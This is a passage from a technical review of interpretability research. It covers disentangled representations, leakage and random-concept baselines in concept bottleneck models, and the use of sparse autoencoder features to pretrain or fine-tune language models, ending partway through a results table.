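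Liang and colleagues ruled this out by supplying perfectly disentangled inputs. Their network received a point's horizontal and vertical coordinates through separate inputs and had to draw a blurred spot there. The training images covered every value of each coordinate but had no spots in one region, such as the middle of the picture. When asked for a spot in the middle, the network drew several spots in the wrong places. It had blended memorised images that had the right horizontal position with others that had the right vertical position. Measurements inside the network showed that its later layers had mixed the two coordinates again.

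The researchers found two remedies. One was to give each coordinate value its own image-sized pattern inside the network and penalise complicated patterns. The other was to add training images of single stripes, with a vertical stripe for each horizontal position and a horizontal stripe for each vertical position. With stripes added, the training data needed grew in proportion to the width of the image, rather than as the cube of the width, as it did with spots alone. Doubling the width therefore required twice as much data with stripes and eight times as much without them.

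The network needed much less data because its training images showed the effect of each factor separately. Its inputs were disentangled in both cases, so disentanglement does not explain the difference. The task is also very simple, and Liang and colleagues do not claim that the same remedies will work everywhere.

Results on photographs are mixed. *FlowComposer* (2026) is about recognising new pairs of attributes and objects, such as a wet dog when the training photographs showed only dry dogs and other wet things. Removing the module that separates attributes from objects lowered the scores on every dataset, although the loss of the module's added capacity could explain some of the drop. On some datasets, the module discarded useful information by separating the two too aggressively. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes the relationship between disentanglement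 and compositional generalisation as still unclear. It cites a 2024 study by Montero and others in which highly disentangled models failed when factors interacted.

### The need for known factors

In most of these experiments, the researchers already knew the true factors. Camposampiero and colleagues used them as training labels, and Liang and colleagues supplied them as inputs. Van Steenkiste and colleagues trained their encoders without labels but needed the true factors to find out which encoders had produced disentangled representations. They state that they were testing whether such representations are useful, assuming they can be obtained.

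When the factors are unknown, it is hard to choose the encoder that would let a model learn from the least data. Locatello and colleagues tried selecting training settings on one labelled dataset and using them on another. When they used the same disentanglement score on both datasets, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 59.3 per cent of trials. When they used a different score on each, the settings did so in 54.9 per cent.

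Measuring disentanglement directly requires many factor labels, or access to the process that generated the data. Someone who has those labels could often use them to train the final classifier instead. Collecting them to find a disentangled encoder would save labels overall only if the same encoder served many tasks.

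## Whether concept bottlenecks work because of their concepts

Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) use concepts that people choose in advance, so there is no need to search for an encoder whose latents happen to match the right factors. CBMs built on meaningless concepts are often nearly as accurate as those built on meaningful ones, even though any benefit from concept-aligned features should be easy to find in these models.

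### Training a bottleneck

A CBM has a concept predictor, which turns an input into concept scores, and a label predictor, which turns those scores into a label. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, describe three ways to train them:

- In *independent* training, the concept predictor learns from labelled concepts and the label predictor learns from their true values. Researchers connect the two afterwards.
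- In *sequential* training, the concept predictor learns first, and the label predictor then learns from its scores.
- In *joint* training, both learn at once by minimising (label error) + λ × (concept error). A small λ favours accurate labels over accurate concepts.

A *post-hoc* CBM starts from a trained, frozen network. Researchers fit a layer, usually linear, that turns the network's activations into concept scores, and then train a label predictor on those scores. The concept layer still needs concept labels, which can come from a different dataset that people have already annotated or from other models. For example, a language model can list concepts for each class, such as whiskers for cats. The image-text model CLIP can then score how well each image matches each concept, or the text-guided detector Grounding DINO can mark where each concept appears.

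*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) takes its concepts from the network instead of a list. The researchers train an SAE on an image classifier's activations and have GPT-4.1 name each latent from example images. GPT-4.1 then labels whether the named concept is present in each of about 1,000 images, and the researchers train a new concept layer on these labels. They do not use the SAE's latents as the bottleneck, because a name is only a hypothesis about what a latent responds to.

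### What the first CBMs promised

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which tested CBMs on grading arthritis in knee X-rays and identifying birds. The CBMs were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and became more accurate when a person corrected wrong concept values. On the X-rays, they also needed fewer training images to match an ordinary network.

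The CBMs learned from labels for clinical signs, such as bone spurs, as well as the final grade, so they received more information about each image. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the saving in data came from the extra labels and how much from making the prediction pass through the concepts.

### How an irrelevant concept can carry the label

Suppose a CBM has to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, its only concept is "is a 4", and the images contain only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. The concept is false for every image, so its true value doesn't help distinguish odd from even. But the concept predictor's scores might be 0.01 for a 0, 0.03 for a 6, 0.08 for a 1 and 0.12 for a 7. A label predictor that outputs "odd" whenever the score is above 0.05 would then classify every image correctly.

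These are *soft* concepts, because the label predictor sees the scores themselves. *Hard* concepts round each score to yes or no. Here every hard concept would be "no", and the label predictor could only guess. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses this difference to measure leakage:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the label y, c is the hard concept, and ĉ is the soft concept. If odd and even digits are equally common, knowing c leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and knowing ĉ leaves none, so the leakage is 1 bit, which is all the information in the label.

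Mahinpei and colleagues ran a similar experiment with real images of digits. The concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the images included neither digit. The CBM still distinguished odd from even digits with 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A concept score reflects an image's distance from the boundary between "present" and "absent", so it preserves some information about how images differ. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction along which the images varied most, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy.

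The researchers used sequential training, so the concept predictor was trained without the odd and even labels. Joint training encourages it to encode extra information. In another of their experiments, the label was positive if at least two of three independent yes-or-no properties were true, but the CBM had concepts for only two of them. Those two determine the label only when they agree, which is half the time, so a classifier given only their true values can reach at most 75 per cent accuracy. The jointly trained CBM exceeded 90 per cent, and each of its two concept scores also carried information about the missing property.

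*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the problem lies in the training objective, which rewards a score for containing information about its concept but does not penalise it for containing other information. In one test, a CBM had to name the shape of an object in Shapes3D images using only its scores for the object's colour and size. Colour and size are unrelated to shape in this dataset, yet the CBM was right 100 per cent of the time.

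### Replacing the concepts with meaningless ones

If the meaning of the concepts matters, replacing them with meaningless ones should make a CBM much less accurate. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. They divided the space of possible images with random planes and defined each concept as being on one side of a plane. Accuracy on odd and even digits, averaged over ten runs, was:

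| Random concepts | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that used the pixels directly reached 99 per cent.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain why accuracy rises with the number of random concepts. Suppose a frozen network's activations have two dimensions, a₁ and a₂, and its own classifier uses their sum. Two random concept scores might be

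s₁ = 2a₁ + a₂

s₂ = a₁ − a₂

Then (2s₁ − s₂)/3 = a₁ + a₂. A linear label predictor can therefore make exactly the same predictions as the original classifier, even though neither score means anything. The same holds in larger networks if the activations lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions and there are at least m random scores. Real activations may lie on a curved surface, but a moderate number of random scores can still preserve most of the information if that surface has few dimensions.

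The researchers tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using CLIP as the frozen network. As they added random projections, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. CBMs with concepts from an annotated dataset, a database of general knowledge or GPT-3 were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random projections.

Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, used dictionary phrases unrelated to the task as random concepts. Their CBMs compare CLIP's representation of an image with its representation of each phrase. The table gives accuracy in per cent for these CBMs, and for a design by Wang and Paschke that arranges concepts in a tree. The meaningful concepts in the ordinary CBM come from a method called Labo, which uses a language model to propose them:

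| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | UCF-101 | CUB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 60 | 200 | 202 | 400 | 400 |
| No bottleneck | 94.6 | 77.5 | 95.0 | 71.7 | 75.3 |
| CBM, random | 89.2 | 68.5 | 79.2 | 52.2 | 68.8 |
| CBM, meaningful | 90.9 | 71.0 | 84.6 | 65.1 | 69.9 |
| Tree, random | 76.5 | 62.0 | 72.8 | 47.1 | 64.9 |
| Tree, meaningful | 91.6 | 72.3 | 84.6 | 65.7 | 70.8 |

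On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of common objects, meaningful concepts raised the CBM's accuracy by less than two percentage points over random phrases. Concepts from a second method gave 91.2 per cent accuracy, also close to the result with random phrases. But on CUB, which has 200 bird species, the gain was 13 points, so random concepts are not always an adequate substitute. In these results, they did worst where classes differ in small details.

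De Santis and colleagues found a more extreme case on CUB with VLG-CBM, a method that assigns each concept to particular classes and looks for it only in images of those classes. When they replaced the concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza", the CBM still came close to the unrestricted network's accuracy of 76.7 per cent and typically needed only one or two concepts per prediction.

The reason is the way VLG-CBM labels images. Suppose it assigns "bird pizza" to cardinals. Grounding DINO will mark the phrase in some photographs of cardinals, but VLG-CBM doesn't check photographs of other birds for it, so it labels the phrase absent from all of them. A concept predictor trained on these labels learns to recognise cardinals.

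### Why accuracy cannot validate the concepts

A CBM can be accurate even if its explanations are false, because its concept scores can carry information about the label that doesn't belong to the named concepts. This leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly harm performance, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. The paper proposes training one classifier on the true concept values and another on the predicted ones. If the predicted values are better at predicting the label, they must contain information beyond the concepts. This check needs true concept labels, which CBMs with automatic labels were designed to do without.

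Schmalwasser and colleagues had true labels for Elements, an artificial dataset in which each object has a shape, a colour and a texture. They trained post-hoc CBMs with several sources of concept labels. For each one, they compared the learned label predictor with the correct rule, under which a red, striped square belongs to the class "red striped square":

| Source of concept labels | Concepts correct | Accuracy, learned predictor | Accuracy, correct rule |
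|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned predictor was nearly perfect in every case, even when the concepts were badly wrong. With Grounding DINO's labels, the correct rule did little better than guessing among the 36 classes. The labels' 85 per cent concept accuracy is misleading, probably because most concepts are absent from any one image, so a detector that often misses a concept will still be right most of the time.

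The second row shows that wrong labels need not produce wrong concepts. Random errors push the concept layer in no consistent direction and largely cancel out. Systematic errors do not cancel. If a labelling model reports a boat whenever it sees water, the concept layer will learn to detect water. For a concept layer of the usual linear kind, the condition for learning the right concept is

E[(c̃(x) − c(x)) × f(x)] = 0

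where c̃ is the automatic label, c the true one and f(x) the network's activations. It holds if the labels are right, or if their errors are uncorrelated with the activations. A low correlation alone is not enough to choose a labelling model, though. Grounding DINO's errors had a slightly lower average correlation with the activations than those of CLIP or DINOv3, yet the correct rule performed far worse with its concepts.

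### Attempts to prevent leakage

Hard concepts round each score to yes or no. This removes the fine differences between scores, which solves the problem in the "is a 4" example. But 100 hard random concepts still gave 78 per cent accuracy at telling odd digits from even ones, because many yes-or-no answers together can identify an image. Rounding also wouldn't help with "bird pizza", since "yes" already means "cardinal".

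Using fewer concepts leaves less room to reconstruct the original activations. De Santis and colleagues measure how many concepts are used with the *number of contributing concepts* (NCC). They multiply each concept's score by its weight in the label predictor, take the absolute values of the products, and count how many of the largest are needed to reach 95 per cent of the total. If the products are 6, 3.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first two account for 96 per cent, so the NCC is 2. A model with a low NCC is easier to inspect, but a low NCC doesn't guarantee that the concepts have meaning. VLG-CBM had an NCC of only about 1.5 with random phrases as its concepts.

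Labeling each concept without regard to class fixes the "bird pizza" problem. When De Santis and colleagues searched for every concept in all the images, accuracy fell substantially for both random and real concepts. Real concepts then did slightly better than random ones when the NCC was low.

Wang and Paschke limit the concepts available to each decision. Their method groups classes into a tree, for example by separating animals from vehicles and then domesticated animals from wild ones. Each branching point has its own concepts, so "side doors" cannot help distinguish a cat from a dog. On CIFAR-10, the tree divided the 60 concepts among four branching points. Random phrases scored 76.5 per cent in the tree, compared with 91.6 per cent for meaningful concepts.

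The 15-point difference suggests that the tree relies much more on meaning than the ordinary CBM does, but two results weaken this interpretation. When each branching point received as many random phrases as the whole ordinary CBM, the tree was about as accurate as that CBM. The tree's lower accuracy with random phrases therefore depends on keeping the number of concepts small. Also, a statistical procedure had selected the meaningful concepts that were most useful for predicting the classes. When Wang and Paschke picked from the meaningful candidates at random, the tree scored 81.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, so careful selection seems to explain more of the difference there than meaning does. On CUB, random selection scored 57.5 per cent, about ten points above random phrases, so meaning seems to matter more for birds.

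Concepts taken from the network's own features should be easier for a CBM to learn and more useful for the task. With an NCC of 5, De Santis and colleagues' method reached 73.7 per cent on CUB, compared with 69.1 per cent for VLG-CBM when it searched all images for each concept. The method did better with real concepts than with random phrases at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two were similar from an NCC of about 10. The researchers acknowledge that leakage remains, because random phrases still score far above chance. The concept names may also be wrong. When GPT-4.1 judged 25 CUB images at once, as in the main experiments, it agreed with human concept labels only 69 per cent of the time, although the human labels were themselves unreliable.

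In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) also draw on SAE latents but add them one at a time, each time choosing the latent that best explains the remaining difference between the CBM and an unrestricted classifier. They report accuracy close to that classifier's with far fewer concepts than other methods that need no concept labels. This procedure selects latents for their usefulness and names them only afterwards, so accuracy doesn't show whether the names are right. However, people can realistically check a few dozen names, and Stammer and colleagues recommend that they do.

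### A bottleneck that penalises extra information

Almudévar and colleagues add a term to the training loss that penalises a score for containing anything beyond its concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the term pulls the score towards 3 in every image with the concept and towards −3 in every image without it. In the digit example, the scores for "is a 4" would all move towards −3, although the digits differ. The model also adds random noise to each score, because otherwise a label predictor could use even the small difference between −3.01 and −2.99. A setting γ controls the strength of the penalty.

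On Shapes3D, the strongest of three penalties reduced accuracy in naming shapes from 100 to 30 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four shapes. This is the right result, because shape cannot be predicted from colour and size. On CUB, where the concepts are relevant to the species, accuracy fell only from 77.6 to 73.5 per cent. The accuracy of the concept predictions hardly changed.

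The researchers also measured how much information the scores carried about properties outside the concept list. In Shapes3D, ordinary CBM scores removed 18 per cent of the uncertainty about the colours of the floor and walls. The weakest penalty cut this to 2.5 per cent, but the model still classified every shape correctly, so a low value on this measure doesn't rule out leakage of the label itself. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, even the strongest penalty only reduced the measure from 18.5 to 17.6 per cent.

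### Correcting a concept by hand

Leakage can make a true correction harmful. Suppose two bird species both have red wings, but the concept predictor usually gives "red wings" a score of 0.7 for species A and 0.95 for species B. The label predictor learns to use this difference. When a user confirms that a bird of species A has red wings, the score rises to 0.95 and the prediction changes to species B.

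A correction replaces the concept's score with a fixed number, usually the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Confirming a concept can therefore produce this kind of jump. Almudévar and colleagues corrected growing numbers of concepts on CIFAR-10, CUB and AwA2, a set of animal photographs, either in random order or starting with the concepts the model was least certain about. With ordinary CBMs, correcting several concepts could increase the error. Two designs that filter the scores before predicting the label responded better, and CBMs with a weak or medium penalty on extra information did best overall.

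On AwA2, where all the models had little leakage, corrections worked about equally well for all of them. This supports leakage as the explanation, but it may not be the only one. The penalised model learns fixed target values for "present" and "absent", so a corrected score is always close to values the label predictor was trained on. An ordinary CBM has no such targets, so an extreme score might cause errors even without leakage.

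Correcting concepts can improve predictions as intended, provided the label predictor relies on the concepts themselves. In an example from De Santis and colleagues, their concept bottleneck model misclassified a skin lesion because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept's contribution to zero produced the right diagnosis. A single example doesn't show how often this happens, and removing a strong contribution could change a prediction even if the concept's name were wrong.

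### Learning from few labels

The random-concept experiments described here vary the number or choice of concepts, not the number of labelled images. They show that meaningful concepts often add little to accuracy when training data are plentiful, but they don't test whether such concepts help more when data are scarce. Koh and colleagues' X-ray result suggests that they may, but that experiment did not include random concepts as a control.

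Such a control is necessary because any narrow bottleneck simplifies the label predictor. In Wang and Paschke's experiments, CLIP describes each image with 512 numbers, so a linear classifier for the ten CIFAR-10 classes has 5,120 weights, not counting offsets. With 60 concepts it has 600, whether or not the concepts mean anything. A classifier with fewer weights may need fewer training examples, so a CBM could learn faster than an unrestricted classifier even if the meaning of its concepts doesn't help.

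A convincing test would train CBMs with real and random concepts on, say, 5, 50 and 500 labelled images per class. Both sets of models would need the same number of concepts, the same selection procedure and the same number of concept labels. If real concepts had a clear advantage at 5 images per class, and that advantage shrank at 500, the concepts' meaning would be a plausible cause.

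## Using learned concepts to train language models

Language models allow a larger test of whether concepts reduce the data a model needs, because an SAE can supply the concepts without anyone labeling the training text. Researchers usually compare how many tokens two models need to reach the same *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 14 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens.

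### Predicting latents alongside tokens

*LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin et al., 2025) introduced CoCoMix, a method that trains a language model to predict both the next token and SAE latents. The latents come from an existing TopK SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on the middle layer of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2.

For each token in the training text, the method first estimates how much each latent affects GPT-2's prediction of the token that actually comes next. The *attribution score* of latent i is

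aᵢ = cᵢ × ∂(−log p)/∂cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the latent's value before TopK sets most values to zero, and p is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to the correct next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces GPT-2's activation. If cᵢ is 2 and raising it slightly lowers the prediction error at a rate of 0.3, the score is −0.6, so the formula as printed gives negative scores to helpful latents. Tack and colleagues probably intended the opposite sign, because they keep the four latents with the highest scores and describe them as the ones that matter most for the prediction. Because the score uses values from before TopK, the four can include a latent that TopK sets to zero for that token.

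The new model then learns to predict the four selected latents. Partway through the network, a linear layer turns the activation hₜ at position t into a list zₜ of 32,768 scores. The loss for this prediction is

L_concept = ¼ Σ CE(zₜ, i)

The sum is over the four latents, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to latent i. The loss is lowest when the model gives each of the four latents a probability of 0.25.

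Next, the model keeps its highest scores and compresses them into a single vector of the same size as hₜ:

ĉₜ = W TopK(zₜ) + b

It places this vector after hₜ in the sequence, so the remaining layers receive h₁, ĉ₁, h₂, ĉ₂ and so on. Training minimises the sum over all positions of

−log f(xₜ₊₁ | h₁…hₜ, ĉ₁…ĉₜ) + λ L_concept

where f is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token xₜ₊₁, and λ is 0.1. GPT-2 and the SAE supply targets only during training. The finished model predicts its own latents.

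### The saving in tokens

The models in the main experiment had 1.38 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. CoCoMix reached the final perplexity of ordinary training with about 43 billion (21.5 per cent) fewer tokens.

Tack and colleagues also trained models of three sizes on 20 billion tokens. They compared CoCoMix with ordinary training and with *distillation*, which trains the new model to imitate GPT-2's output probabilities. Accuracy is the average over five multiple-choice tests of common sense and reasoning:

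| Parameters | Training | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | Ordinary | 25.3 | 42.7% |
| | Distillation | 25.2 | 42.8% |
| | CoCoMix | 24.7 | 42.9% |
| 386 million | Ordinary | 16.3 | 46.8% |
| | Distillation | 16.4 | 47.0% |
| | CoCoMix | 15.9 | 47.5% |
| 1.38 billion | Ordinary | 14.3 | 48.7% |
| | Distillation | 14.2 | 49.1% |
| | CoCoMix | 13.9 | 49.7% |

CoCoMix had the lowest perplexity at every size, but the differences are small. A drop from 14.3 to 13.9 lowers the average prediction error (the logarithm of perplexity) by about 1 per cent, from 2.66 to 2.63. Late in training, error falls so slowly that ordinary training can need many more tokens for the same reduction.

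The accuracy gain at the largest size is less convincing. Three-fifths of it comes from one test, WinoGrande, where the CoCoMix model scored 53.0 per cent and the ordinarily trained model scored 50.0. Each question has two options, so the ordinary model did no better than guessing. The table gives one figure per model, with no estimate of the variation between runs.

The two larger models have several times as many parameters as GPT-2, so they learned from the latents of a weaker model. Distillation helped them little. When the researchers changed the training text to mathematics, which GPT-2 was not trained to specialise in, distillation fell behind ordinary training partway through, while CoCoMix stayed ahead.

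### The cost in computation

CoCoMix needs fewer tokens than ordinary training but more computation per token, because later layers also process the inserted vectors. An online summary of the conference version, *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (2026), gives 3.37 × 10¹⁸ operations for the 69-million-parameter model, 17 per cent more than the 2.88 × 10¹⁸ for ordinary training on the same number of tokens.

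The extra cost should be much higher for the largest model. It has 24 layers and inserts the concept vectors after the sixth, so 18 layers process two vectors per token. This makes 6 + 2 × 18 = 42 layer passes per token instead of 24. The ordinary model has slightly wider layers, which Tack and colleagues used to equalise the number of parameters. Allowing for this and for the output layers, CoCoMix needs roughly 1.67 times as much computation per token. (The same count for the smallest model gives 1.17, in line with the published figures.)

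With 21.5 per cent fewer tokens, total computation would be 0.785 × 1.67, or about 1.3 times that of ordinary training. This excludes the computation needed to produce the targets with GPT-2 and the SAE. The summary's claim that CoCoMix reaches the same perplexity with less computation overall is plausible for the smallest model but does not fit this estimate for the largest. CoCoMix would therefore be attractive when text is scarce but computation is plentiful.

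The extra computation could also cause some of the improvement. To check this, Tack and colleagues inserted *pause tokens*, learned vectors with no concept targets, at the same layer of the 69-million-parameter model. According to the summary, perplexity was 25.3 with ordinary training, 25.1 with pause tokens and 24.7 with CoCoMix, so extra computation alone accounts for about a third of the gain at this size. The researchers report this comparison only for the smallest model, where the extra computation per token is lowest.

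### Whether the targets need to mean anything

Other experiments on the smallest model tested parts of the method separately. Predicting the latents without inserting the vector lowered perplexity modestly. Inserting the vector without training it to predict latents had little effect. Combining prediction and insertion worked best. Adding the concept vector to hₜ also helped, but less than placing it separately in the sequence.

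Choosing the four latents by attribution, rather than by how active they were, saved 17.5 per cent of the tokens. This shows the choice of targets matters, but the attribution score is calculated using the correct next token. Latents chosen this way may help because they carry more information about that token, whether or not they match concepts people would recognise.

Tack and colleagues also had the new model directly predict GPT-2's full activation vector instead of the SAE latents. Perplexity got worse with all three error measures they tried. They suggest that the SAE separates meaningful concepts from noise. But the SAE targets are also sparse, discrete rather than continuous, and already filtered for relevance by attribution, and any of these differences could make them easier to learn from.

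A control with a random dictionary would help to separate the explanations, but neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes one. Renumbering the latents would not be enough, because the model could learn the new numbers just as easily. A better control would train an SAE with a frozen random encoder, like those of Korznikov and colleagues, on the same GPT-2 activations. Its latents would still carry information about the text, and the number of targets and the attribution step could stay the same. If these targets saved as many tokens as the original ones, the learned features would not be the reason for the gain.

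Other discrete targets might work. In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) group sequences of tokens into a limited set of codes, which they call concepts, and train a model to predict the codes along with the tokens. They report that the extra objective improves language models. The codes come from compressing the text, without an SAE, so the benefit of an additional prediction target is not specific to SAE features.

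*Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) treats a set of synonyms as a concept and uses these sets to further train existing models. To control for meaning, it replaces each set with the same number of random words, so "large" and "huge" might become "violin" and "Tuesday". Another control trains an ordinary model on four extra copies of each text, with synonyms substituted for the content words, to test whether seeing more varied wording is enough.

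Beating the random sets doesn't show that a method improves on ordinary training, though, because training a model to associate "big" with "violin" could make it worse. The experiment therefore also needs its ordinary baseline, trained on the same data without the concept objective. For SAE latents, random targets that still carry information about the text would be a fairer control than targets that contradict it.

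### Sparse units inside the model

Researchers can also build sparsity into the new model instead of borrowing latents from another. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba et al., 2025) applies the TopK rule to the output of every layer except the last two, keeping only the 64 largest values in each, so that the layer's neurons can serve as SAE latents. Because no separate SAE is trained, a missing concept cannot be the result of an SAE failing to learn it. Researchers can also follow the same neuron through training without having to match SAE dictionaries between checkpoints.

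Takahashi and colleagues found that training worked better when they introduced sparsity gradually. A layer's output is

y = αf(x) + (1 − α)f(x) ⊙ m

where f is the usual activation function and m is 1 for the 64 largest entries of x and 0 for the rest. The symbol ⊙ means that the vectors are multiplied entry by entry. Over the first fifth of training, α falls from 1 to 0. When it is 0.5, a neuron outside the top 64 passes on half of its usual value, and by the end of this stage it passes on nothing.

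They trained sparse and ordinary versions of six model sizes on about 20 billion tokens. The results for the largest models, with 24 layers and activation vectors of 2,048 dimensions, were:

| | Ordinary | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out text | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 38.8% | 35.1% |
| ARC-Easy accuracy | 64.1% | 32.6% |
| ARC-Challenge accuracy | 29.5% | 21.4% |
| WinoGrande accuracy | 53.2% | 52.3% |
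| OpenBookQA accuracy | 25.4% | 27.8% |
| HellaSwag accuracy | 37.5% | 27.9% |

Average accuracy over the six tests fell from 41.4 to 32.9 per cent, and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, nearly halved. An ordinary model with only eight layers of the same width had a lower perplexity (11.22) than the 24-layer sparse model. These results contradict Takahashi and colleagues' description of the accuracy differences as just a few points and their conclusion that sparsity does not materially degrade performance.

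Higher perplexity doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy either. A sparse model with a perplexity of 12.32 scored 33.7 per cent on ARC-Easy, while a smaller ordinary model with a slightly worse perplexity of 12.67 scored 55.6 per cent. The sparse models seem to have lost something that these questions require but perplexity barely reflects.

The evidence for interpretability is also limited. In the sparse models, each neuron's activity was concentrated on fewer distinct tokens, and one neuron responded to words about work. But the TopK rule forces most neurons to be silent on any given token, which could narrow their activity without making them track concepts. SAEs trained on random networks also have latents that respond to narrow sets of tokens. The performance comparison includes only ordinary and sparse models, so it measures how much sparsity reduces performance but cannot show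 whether meaningful sparse units are better for learning than meaningless ones.

### A built-in concept layer

The company Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to represent named concepts from the start. Unlike most language models, it learns by filling in masked tokens within blocks of text, a method called masked diffusion. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes an automated system that compiled more than 33,000 concepts and used them to label over a trillion tokens of training text.

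Just before the output layer, the model divides its activation vector h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts. The second, û, is a similar sum for a larger set of concepts that the model learns without labels, and the residual ε is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so each next-token score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts.

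The labels apply to passages rather than single tokens, so the concept loss uses the probability that a concept appears at least once:

P = 1 − Π(1 − kₜ)

where kₜ is the concept's predicted value at token t. For values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, P is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93. To limit leakage, the training procedure sometimes replaces the predicted named concepts with the labelled ones before passing them on. Other loss terms train the unlabelled part to account for what the named concepts miss, without duplicating them.

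An exact sum does not show that the concepts do useful work. Since ε is defined as h − k̂ − û, the three parts would add up to h even if the concept directions were random. Guide Labs discourages the model from relying on ε by randomly dropping it during training, and measures the result with a *concept contribution* score:

(|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |E|)

K, U and E are the amounts that k̂, û and ε add to a token's score. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the later version of the report, gives an average of 0.876 for Steerling-8B on this measure. That figure includes unlabelled concepts, so it does not mean that named concepts account for 88 per cent of a prediction. The absolute values can also hide cancellation. If K is 5, U is −4 and E is 1, the measure is 0.9, although the residual supplies half of the net total of 2.

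A language model's ratings give better evidence that the named concepts kept their meanings. It rated how well each concept's name matched the output tokens the concept made more likely, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. The training objective did not directly reward this match.

### What the concept layer costs

To measure the effect on performance, Guide Labs trained ordinary and diffusion models with and without the concept layer, on the same data and over a thousandfold range of computation. For each type, they fitted the lowest loss achievable with an amount of computation C to a curve of the form

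L = aC^α

so a more negative α means that loss falls faster. The concept layer changed α from −0.060 to −0.070 in ordinary models and from −0.053 to −0.072 in diffusion models. For ordinary models, a thousandfold increase in computation would multiply the loss by 0.66 without the layer and by 0.62 with it.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* attributes the steeper improvement to the concept list, which stayed the same size as the models grew. The concept layer made up about 89 per cent of all parameters in a model with 10 million, but only about 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. The smallest models therefore used most of their parameters for concepts, which raised their loss and made the later improvement look steeper. That improvement doesn't mean that concepts help large models learn.

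The steeper curve also extrapolated poorly to Steerling-8B, predicting a loss of about 2.25 when the actual loss was 2.72. A formula that includes a minimum loss, which more computation cannot reduce, came closer, predicting 2.61. Guide Labs describes the concept layer as imposing a small, fixed penalty that does not grow with scale. The experiments are consistent with this over the range they cover, but the curves alone do not establish the size of the penalty at eight billion parameters.

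At that size, the published comparison is between Steerling-8B and other organisations' models. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that the model outperforms LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B with less computation. The comparison shows that a model with a concept layer can be reasonably capable, but it cannot isolate the layer's effect because the models also differ in their training data and methods.

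The scaling experiments compare models with and without the layer, but they don't include a model whose layer was trained on shuffled labels. Shuffling each passage's labels would keep the parameter count and the extra losses the same while removing the connection between labels and text. This control would show whether the layer worsens performance because of the added parameters and losses or because the model has to represent these particular concepts.

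### Choosing examples for fine-tuning

Features can also guide *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, without changing the model's design. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, used SAE latents to choose 100 examples from much larger collections of instructions and responses. They ran Gemma 3 12B and its SAE over each collection and gave every latent an importance score:

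importanceⱼ = μⱼ‖wⱼ‖ / Hⱼ

Here μⱼ is the latent's average activation and ‖wⱼ‖ is the length of its dictionary direction. Hⱼ is the entropy of its positive values, which is higher when the latent's strength varies more. The formula therefore gives higher scores to latents that are frequent, strong and steady. The method takes the top four latents, adds a randomly chosen fifth for variety, and selects the 100 examples whose final token activates these five most.

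Swift and Psounis fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples from UltraChat and Qwen 3 8B on examples from Alpaca. They compared their method with random selection, with training on the full collection, and with two other selection methods. GRAPE prefers examples that the model already finds likely, and S2L uses a smaller model's learning curves. AlpacaEval measures how often a judging model prefers the answers to a reference model's, and the leaderboard score combines several standard benchmarks. The results are averages over three seeds:

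| | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, leaderboard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 0.31 | 26.85 | 12.16 | 42.58 |
| 100 random examples | 0.00 | 24.13 | 12.00 | 40.80 |
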